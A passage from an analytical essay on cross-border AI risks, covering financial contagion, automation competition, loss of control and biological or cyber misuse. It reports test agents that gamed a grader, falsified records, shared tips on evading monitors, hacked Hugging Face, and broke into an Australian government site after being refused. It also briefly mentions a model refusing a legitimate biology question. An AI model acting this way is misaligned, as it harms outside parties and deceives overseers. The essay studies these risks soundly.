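The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) considers a hypothetical scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less profitable than they thought, and American shares fall by 45% over 18 months. It estimates that British GDP would fall by 2.2 percentage points, even though Britain's stock market contains few AI companies. About half of that fall would come from higher borrowing costs for companies everywhere, and about a third from lower share prices. British banks would survive, because they have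 passed tests based on worse conditions.

The success of AI could also cause financial problems abroad. Companies that build data centres compete with governments and other businesses for the world's savings, which can push up interest rates. If a government's debt equals a year of national output, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates will eventually add 1% of national output to its yearly interest payments. A country that hardly used AI would still face the higher rates, and would find them harder to afford than countries where AI speeds up growth.

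Evidence that any of this is happening is still limited. The Bank says only that AI investment may be contributing to higher interest rates, which have also risen because of the conflict in the Middle East and energy costs. Major share indices fell by about 4% to 6% in the three months before the November warning, with little effect on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

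A financial crisis that started with AI would be a cross-border risk, since people could lose their jobs in countries that had neither built the data centres nor lent money for them. It would not by itself endanger humanity, because economies recover from financial crises. Governments can do a lot to protect their economies, for example by making their banks keep larger reserves against losses. They need foreign regulators' help mainly to find out who has lent to whom.

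### Competition between countries

The effects on trade, tax and finance could make some countries much poorer, but they don't explain how economic change could endanger all of humanity. Competition between countries might explain it, because if every country that limited automation fell behind its rivals, all of them might end up automating more than their citizens wanted. The political consequences that Kulveit and colleagues fear could then follow everywhere.

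The pressure is clearest in export industries. The head of the Indian company Coforge says in Singh's article that clients used to ask how many people it could provide, but now ask how many they still need. If India forbade its IT companies to automate, those clients could move their contracts to a country that allowed it, and India would lose both the business and the jobs the ban was meant to protect. Bangladesh would have the same problem if it tried to protect its garment workers while factories elsewhere automated.

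Much work faces no foreign competition. A hospital in Dhaka doesn't lose patients to a hospital in Warsaw if it employs more nurses. A government could require human teachers, judges or carers, though the country would give up some of the savings from AI. A large market like the EU could go further and require every company that sells insurance to Europeans, including foreign insurers, to have people decide their claims. If a small country tried this, insurers might leave.

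Over time, however, a country that protects jobs by limiting AI could fall far behind its rivals economically. Suppose its economy grows by 2% a year while theirs grow by 5%. After 25 years its economy is 64% larger, but its rivals' economies have doubled relative to it. If the rivals grow by 10% a year instead, their economies become between six and seven times as large relative to it as they were at the start.

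People disagree about whether falling behind in this way would force a country to give in. In the example, its citizens are richer than before, and countries do keep policies that slow their growth. Many European countries have had shorter working hours than the United States for decades, although this lowers their output per person. But that gap is small compared with a sixfold one. With a sixfold gap, skilled workers and companies might leave for richer countries, taking their taxes with them, and foreigners could outbid citizens for houses and land. The government might also fear for its security, since a much richer rival can afford a much stronger army.

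Poorer countries have the least say in how AI develops. Korinek and Stiglitz expect rich countries and China to decide most of its direction. Other governments can encourage uses that help workers, such as software that advises small farmers on what to plant, but they can't stop foreign companies from automating the work their countries export.

Competition could also weaken Jedlička's objection that countries are too different for disempowerment to be global. Different institutions protect humanity only if the countries that keep people in charge can continue to do so under competition. If competition erased those differences, mass unemployment could go from a risk within many countries to a risk to humanity as a whole. For this to happen, the gap in growth would have to be very large and last for decades, even the biggest economies would have to be unable to shelter their people from it,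 and people who lost their jobs would have to lose their political power permanently.

The argument about competition rests on much weaker evidence than the other three. Indian companies are under pressure to automate, but this doesn't show that whole countries would be unable to resist that pressure. These companies' clients also want cheaper software, which benefits people. Economic competition may therefore be a route to a danger for all of humanity, but it doesn't prove that such a danger exists.

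### What governments can do alone

Some remedies work even if no other country adopts them, while others fail unless several countries take part.

| Remedy | Could one country do it alone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Employers must still need people for other work |
| Income support | Yes, if it can tax the winners | The winners may be abroad |
| A public fund that owns shares | Yes | Poor countries have little money to invest |
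| A token tax | Partly | Companies can run their own models, and other countries may retaliate |
| Rules for dividing multinationals' profits | No | Low-tax countries gain by staying out |
| Payments from winning to losing countries | No | Voters in the winning countries have to agree |

Public ownership can help across borders, because a public fund can buy shares in foreign companies. In the trade example, the poor country's income fell from 21.0 to 17.7. If the country owned about 5% of the world's capital, the returns would bring its income back to 21.0 without a treaty. But a country that lives by selling cheap labour is unlikely to be able to afford that much capital. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that companies give shares to a public fund in return for government help, but a poor country has little help to offer a foreign AI company.

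Sharing the gains is therefore most important for the countries least able to bring it about. Korinek and Stiglitz note that supporters of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, usually mean everyone in their own country. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a payment to people in every country but recognise how hard it is to send money across borders. They also suggest letting poorer countries use new inventions before the patents expire. Inventors would lose little money, since most of their profit comes from rich countries. But this would help less with AI, because companies can keep their algorithms secret instead of patenting them.

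Rich countries have some selfish reasons to share the gains from AI. If people in poorer countries came to see trade as a way for foreigners to extract money from them, their governments might close their markets. Poorer countries can gain bargaining power by acting together. Korinek and Stiglitz propose that they form a common competition authority, since some technology companies are worth more than a small country's annual output. The companies' home governments have less reason to restrain them, because those governments share in the profits.

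The case for joint action is weak for many job losses. The United States can tax most of the leading AI companies, so it doesn't need a treaty to support an American clerk who loses a job to AI. The Philippines could also support its own workers if its outsourcing industry earned more while employing fewer people, as long as enough of the money stayed in the country. Other governments could offer advice on retraining, but neither country would need their agreement.

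A worldwide limit on automation would be even harder to justify on present evidence. It would hold back software that replaces a call centre, but also cheap medical advice for a village without a doctor. Countries would also disagree about which jobs to protect, because one country may want to keep a job that another sees as a cost to cut. An agreement on taxing profits would let each country decide which jobs to protect and help it pay to support people who lose their jobs.

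## Why would losing control of an AI system in one country endanger others?

Economic harms that cross borders begin with people's decisions, such as a bank choosing to pay an Indian software company less, but loss of control could hurt people abroad without anyone choosing to harm them. The argument that it endangers other countries has four premises, and each requires more than an ordinary fault.

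| Premise | What would have to be true | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues aims its developers did not intend | It keeps working towards something they did not want, or by means they did not want | A wrong answer or a crash |
| It can resist correction | It carries on after people notice and try to stop it | A fault that continues because nobody has noticed |
| It can act through networks that cross borders | It can reach computers, money or people in other countries | The same product failing separately in several countries |
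| Other states cannot shield themselves | Even a well-prepared country could not keep it out or limit the damage at a bearable cost | Damage to a country with poor security |

People can lose control of an AI system that isn't hostile to them. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes in Australia outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, notes that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it.

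The gym's failure was brief because staff could put the customer back on the list. In a lasting failure, the system would keep running after its developers tried to stop it. Copies might be running on computers the developers couldn't find, or hospitals and power companies might rely on the system too heavily to switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses both problems, and the chance that nobody detects the danger in time, as reasons an off switch may not be enough. It also warns that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the rest. For instance, showing that an agent broke into a company's computers does not establish that people could not have stopped it.

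### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products, and gave each one a practice program to break into through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

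About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and the agents' written reasoning.

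The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. In their reasoning, they assumed that an automatic grader would check how they got those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

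Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, when its AI-based monitoring software flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after an alarm led its staff to agents that had taken over part of its research computers.

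OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

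The known harm was small. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, which work like passwords. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their developers did not intend. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and attacked it anyway. Some also ruined their own chances of passing the test by running experiments that might help the other agents. But these aims may have been shallow. The agents may have treated one another's messages as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work together in some settings. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced it. An agent that cheats for a good score has no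 obvious reason to continue once the test is over. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

There is much less evidence that the agents could resist correction. Shortly before the attack, OpenAI closed one of the routes that earlier agents had been using, which also erased their messages. New agents set up another message board within days. The tendency to cooperate therefore survived a partial repair, but this doesn't show that any agent could withstand being shut down. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, some just noted that their access had stopped working and waited. Most of the others had already stopped running, probably because an outside process had ended them.

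Some agents falsified the records of what they were doing, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All of these were small tests, and wherever the agents explained their interest in tampering, their aim was to fool the grader, not people. However, the records were so long that METR had to use an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on this same model. METR says the model made many errors, and METR can't rule out that it lied.

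In a more worrying case, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki to share tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others to find. This was a form of resistance to correction, though the moderators could only delete pages and could not switch the agents off. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which suggests that the company could stop them once it knew about them.

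### The Australian government website

An earlier incident in Australia is clearer evidence of danger across borders than the July attack, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have headquarters in the United States. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese said that the website had refused the agent's requests and that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", as LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach* reports.

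The Australian government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI's staff found it in a later review of billions of agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. They told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by writing to an address where the public can report security flaws. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. Albanese announced it on 23 September and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*.

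OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had read some internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

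The incident shows that an agent run by a company in one country can break into government computers in another. It is weaker evidence of unintended aims than the July attack, because the agent was looking for the kind of information OpenAI had asked for, and only its method was unintended. Nobody tried to stop the agent at the time, so nobody knows whether it would have resisted.

It is also unclear whether Australia could have protected itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated", so better security might have prevented it. But he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic,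 Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems.

### Could people stop a more capable system?

Experts who disagree about loss of control mostly accept that AI agents misbehave, but they dispute whether people could still stop much more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence was too thin to tell whether future ones would. The summer's incidents don't refute this, because they fall far short of what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control.

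Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, is more alarmed. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" that AI systems would take over within three years. He meant that they would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that resisting them would be like one person trying to stop the American army. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI but was speaking for himself.

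In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures imply a chance of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. In November he said that if companies built AI as fast as they could, the odds of a takeover would be like a coin toss. He expects them to go more slowly, which would make the risk much lower. He acknowledges that his numbers don't come from a mathematical model.

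The Hugging Face attack differed from an attempted takeover mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which introduces Christiano's lectures. These differences are large, but Christiano expects them to matter less as AI does more of the work to improve AI, which could soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. He calls the harms so far "very small-scale" but thinks similar behaviour in much more powerful systems could do irreversible damage, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

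Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, several times the forecasting tournament's figure of roughly 3%. Hinton used to say that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In November 2026 he said that Christiano now talked about 18 months, which he found "terrifying", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that a figure of 10% from Hinton was "not grounded on science". Huang is right that no experiment produced the number, but no experiment produced the very low estimates either, so his objection is a reason to be unsure rather than to feel safe.

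Another critic, Milton Mueller, argues that computer scientists overlook the social, political and physical constraints that would keep AI from becoming all-powerful, according to Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*. On this view, AI is a collection of separate applications, which existing laws already cover. The physical constraints are real, since an agent needs chips and electricity, which people control. The legal point is weaker, because laws on medical devices or copyright would not have stopped an unreleased research model from breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

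An opinion article in RealClearWorld (2026), published months before the incidents became public, describes AI's failures as engineering and governance problems that testing, outside audits and clear standards can solve. OpenAI's later findings give this some support. Its models were over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, according to CyberScoop. That is a big improvement, but the total number of failures also depends on how many agents are running. If one run in 1,000 went wrong in testing and one in 100,000 in the public product, a company with ten million runs a day would still have 100 failures every day.

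After a 2025 summit in Paris, an essay from Brookings, an American think tank, advised policymakers to spend most of their time on risks more urgent than human extinction, while still trying to understand that danger. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some precautions could reduce both kinds of risk. Keeping agents off the internet during tests, for example, would prevent small break-ins now and might also help contain a far more dangerous system later.

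### A few companies, and victims everywhere

The main argument against treating loss of control as a matter for all countries is that very few companies, mainly in the United States and China, can build frontier AI, so everyone else would be safe if those companies' own governments regulated them well. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models.

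The incidents support this argument. OpenAI, an American company, ran both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agent that entered the Australian website. An American law requiring stronger isolation during tests might have protected Australia without any action by Australia. OpenAI has since restricted its agents' internet access and delayed some training. American officials also have the power to find out more. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

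But domestic regulation protects everyone only if every country with a frontier developer regulates well. Suppose there are 12 developers, eight in one country and four in another. Each has a 2% chance of seriously losing control of a system in a given year, which strict rules would cut to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each developer's failures as independent of the others'.

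| Who has strict rules? | Chance of at least one serious loss of control in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 22% |
| Only the country with eight developers | 9% |
| Both countries | 2% |

Two governments could remove most of the danger of losing control of an AI system without a global treaty. If only one of them acted, most of the remaining danger would come from the four companies in the other country, and people in the country that acted would still be exposed to it.

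The argument from concentration also assumes that few companies will be able to build such systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, though it competes with the makers of these models and so has an interest in stressing their dangers. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no government can recall the copies. Running many agents for days takes a lot of computing power, so governments could still monitor the companies that rent it out. Even so, regulating a dozen developers would protect the world less if thousands of organisations could run equally capable agents.

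Self-interest should lead a government to prevent the worst failures, since its own citizens would be among the victims. The government has less reason to stop an AI agent from reading a few files on a foreign website, because the harm falls on another country.

Loss of control could therefore harm people in any country, even though most of the risk comes from a few sources. Mass unemployment is different, because each government can influence what its own employers do. Even a brief loss of control can endanger people in other countries, as in Australia. It would put all of humanity at risk only if the system could also resist correction for a long time and no country could protect itself. The incidents of 2026 don't show either condition.

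### Countries without frontier developers

A country with no frontier developer can't inspect the training or testing that might endanger it. But it can improve the security of its websites, look for intruders and demand prompt warnings from foreign companies. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. A task force is also examining how the law applies when an AI agent gains unauthorised access that nobody intended.

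Australia has more influence than most such countries. Its prime minister could speak to Altman directly, and Kwon travelled from the United States to answer the inquiry's questions. OpenAI also wanted something from Australia. LBC reports that in the same month as Albanese's announcement, the company had urged Australia to reconsider its ban on training AI models with the country's creative work. A small country with few customers and nothing OpenAI wanted would find it harder to get answers.

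Such a country may also depend on the developer to learn about an incident. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents. If a developer did not search, or did not publish what it found, victims abroad could remain unaware of a break-in.

Even defending against an attack may require foreign AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Countries without frontier developers therefore have a reason to want capable open-weight models, even though the spread of those models would make it harder for a few governments to protect everyone.

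## Why does catastrophic misuse of AI cross borders?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is deliberate, unlike the incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone having planned the attack. Its biological and cyber forms cross borders in different ways. A disease travels with infected people, while a cyberattack can spread because hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries run the same software. A country well protected against one may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

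### Does AI help beginners with dangerous biology?

Researchers measure how much AI helps by running uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues point out that an uplift study of a real weapon might break national laws or the treaty against biological weapons. Researchers therefore usually set harmless tasks that need similar skills.

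AI models already know a lot about virology. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists in a test of working out why virus experiments fail. But beginners who use AI don't get the full benefit of that knowledge. They scored 28% on the same test, above the experts' average of 22% but below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

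AI helps beginners most with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The study covered eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with LLMs did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

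The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked without guidance for eight weeks in 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models without the usual filters for dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet.

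Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

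A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that earlier studies were much smaller. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Year | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Planning exercise | No significant benefit from AI |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
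| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | The AI group did better, but the study was too small to be conclusive |
| 2026 | 57 beginners | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 2026 | 153 beginners | Laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks, but more progress with AI |

The 2026 results suggest that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes. This may be because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

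The models' advice was an obstacle too, along with the participants' lack of practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model. Only another laboratory trial could show how much the better advice helps.

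### Why information is not a weapon

Even a beginner who passed every task in the trial would have been far from making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which nobody had to combine into a complete project. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that an attacker couldn't just put genetic material into cells and expect a virus to emerge. An attacker would also have to avoid attracting attention throughout the work.

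People who want to commit a biological attack rarely have the knowledge and resources to do it. Dario Amodei fears that AI will give them the missing skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened.

Experts who accept the same studies can still disagree about the danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people around the world would try to start an epidemic, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. It would rise only to 0.14% if AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but to almost 10% if AI made each attempt a hundred times as likely. The whole world would share that risk, whichever countries the 1,000 people lived in.

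No uplift study has found close to a hundredfold effect in a laboratory. The studies provide little evidence about trained biologists, who might use AI to attempt something more ambitious. They also don't show that AI could help anyone make a pathogen extreme enough to threaten all of humanity.

### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies screen their orders, checking whether the DNA could come from a dangerous organism or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Because a disease can spread from anywhere, one supplier with weak screening can put people in other countries at risk, even if every other supplier is careful.

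Screening DNA orders costs money and sometimes means turning down a sale. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. He wants the American government to make screening compulsory.

In November 2026 the United States took a step in that direction. Researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

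The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Congress could close that gap, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports a law that would cover every supplier selling to American or foreign customers. But the United States has little power over a foreign company that sells nothing there. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar point about the new policy, which applies only within the United States.

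Screening could still spread without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have begun their own efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also influence foreign companies that want access to the American market. A Danish supplier that had to screen its American orders, for example, might find it simpler to screen all of them.

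However, voluntary adoption may leave out some suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030, more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers. That would be good progress, but up to a fifth of companies might still not screen both.

### One flaw in many countries

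Software poses a different danger because the same flaw can exist in millions of computers at once. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used on millions of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The flaws may affect versions dating back to 2004, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

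AI helped to find the flaws. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that proving the flaws could be exploited was close to the limit of what people could do, and that frontier AI had made it substantially easier. The researchers were trying to get the flaws fixed, but a working attack tool leaked the day before the fixes came out.

Attackers began trying to use the flaws within hours. A scan found about 884,000 computers on the internet running older versions of PHP that no longer receive regular support, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. These are computers an attacker could reach, not successful break-ins. Less than a month later, PHP's developers had to fix another group of critical flaws, some as dangerous as the first two, according to Cybernews' *PHP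 releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

Countries that use the same software share its flaws, but they can also share the fixes. One team's fix was available to every country at once, and security agencies in Britain and the EU gave similar advice without a new agreement. A government can order its own ministries to install an update, but it can't force a foreign hotel chain that holds its citizens' passport details to install it. Many forgotten systems will never get the update.

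The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 shows how far damage can spread, though it did not depend on AI. The attackers hid destructive software in an update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine. Within hours the software had reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even companies in Russia. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for the attack. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

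About three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for one of the flaws the software used. But once NotPetya was inside a company's network, it could also spread to computers that had the fix, so poor security in one office could put well-secured offices at risk.

NotPetya caused harm across borders, but it didn't come close to threatening humanity. Maersk rebuilt most of its computer network in about ten days. An attack that cut off electricity or water in many countries for months would be much harder to recover from, because the people making repairs would need those services too.

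### Most attacks in 2026 were ordinary

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used automated tools designed to test an organisation's defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into computer systems, and some made services unavailable.

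The attackers looked for systems that anyone could reach from the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. They had not discovered new kinds of weakness, but they worked faster than before. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Ordinary precautions, such as strong passwords and taking forgotten systems offline, protect against attacks like these.

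The NCSC's annual figures also suggest that most attacks were far from catastrophic. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, of which 80 (about 4%) were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These figures cover all kinds of incidents, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

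Larger attacks may follow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects criminals to use AI-powered software by 2028 to attack essential British services with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for ransom, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in a break-in, with people stepping in only for the most important decisions.

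Defenders can use the same abilities. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they hadn't known about. AI makes the internet safer if defenders find a flaw first and everyone installs the fix. But if a flaw takes minutes to find and the fix takes months to install, attackers have months to exploit it.

### Weaknesses in shared encryption

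Encryption scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it, and much of the world relies on the same few methods. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing one company's software would not remove them.

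The companies told the American government about their findings, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards. Those standards use different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. The US National Security Agency has called for a faster switch in systems related to national security, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

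Secrecy gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. OpenAI and Anthropic noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so someone in another country might find the same weaknesses and not report them. A country can change the encryption on its own computers without a treaty, but protecting a message usually requires both sender and recipient to support the new method. If a bank in Ghana upgrades and its partner in Brazil doesn't, the two may have to keep using the old method or stop exchanging data.

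### Models that no government can recall

A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. It can't do this with copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use such models offline, where nobody monitors them, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. A ban in one country would stop that country's companies from releasing more of these models, but people elsewhere would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

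Russian hackers already adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work because it is easier than building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

Models designed for biology raise similar concerns. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23% of the most capable biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open. Another survey, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the same tools help scientists develop medicines and vaccines, so restricting them would also lead to preventable deaths.

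A model released in one country can also influence what companies elsewhere consider safe. Before releasing its Beam model, the American company Reflection tested whether it gave beginners more help with planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge how much danger one more model would add, but if every developer compares its model with the most helpful one already available, each can add a little risk and call its own contribution small.

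There is a strong case for using open models to defend against attacks. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a Chinese open model, which it could run without sending details of the attack to anyone else. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of a tool it needed in an emergency.

Biologists have a similar problem with commercial models that refuse legitimate questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the research blog bede.im, describes asking several models one question about a laboratory method used to diagnose infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, while four open-weight models answered, and an expert scored the best answers at 85%. A single question doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

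Developers of commercial models could reduce the need for open ones by giving hospitals, security teams and researchers special access. But a small country's hospital might have to prove its identity to a foreign company during an attack, and the company could refuse or withdraw access. Open models avoid that dependence. The NCSC expects capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

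The case for openness is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix around the world. Developing and testing a vaccine for a new pathogen may take months, while the disease continues to spread. A government could therefore reasonably restrict a model that gave substantial help with pathogens but allow one that was good at finding software flaws.

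### Defences that one country can build

Some defences protect a country even if its neighbours do nothing, while others mainly send an attacker elsewhere.

| Defence | What one country can achieve alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software updates | Protects its own systems from known flaws | Updates to foreign systems that hold its data or connect to its own |
| Watching for outbreaks and preparing hospitals | Finds infections sooner and saves lives | Early warning of outbreaks abroad |
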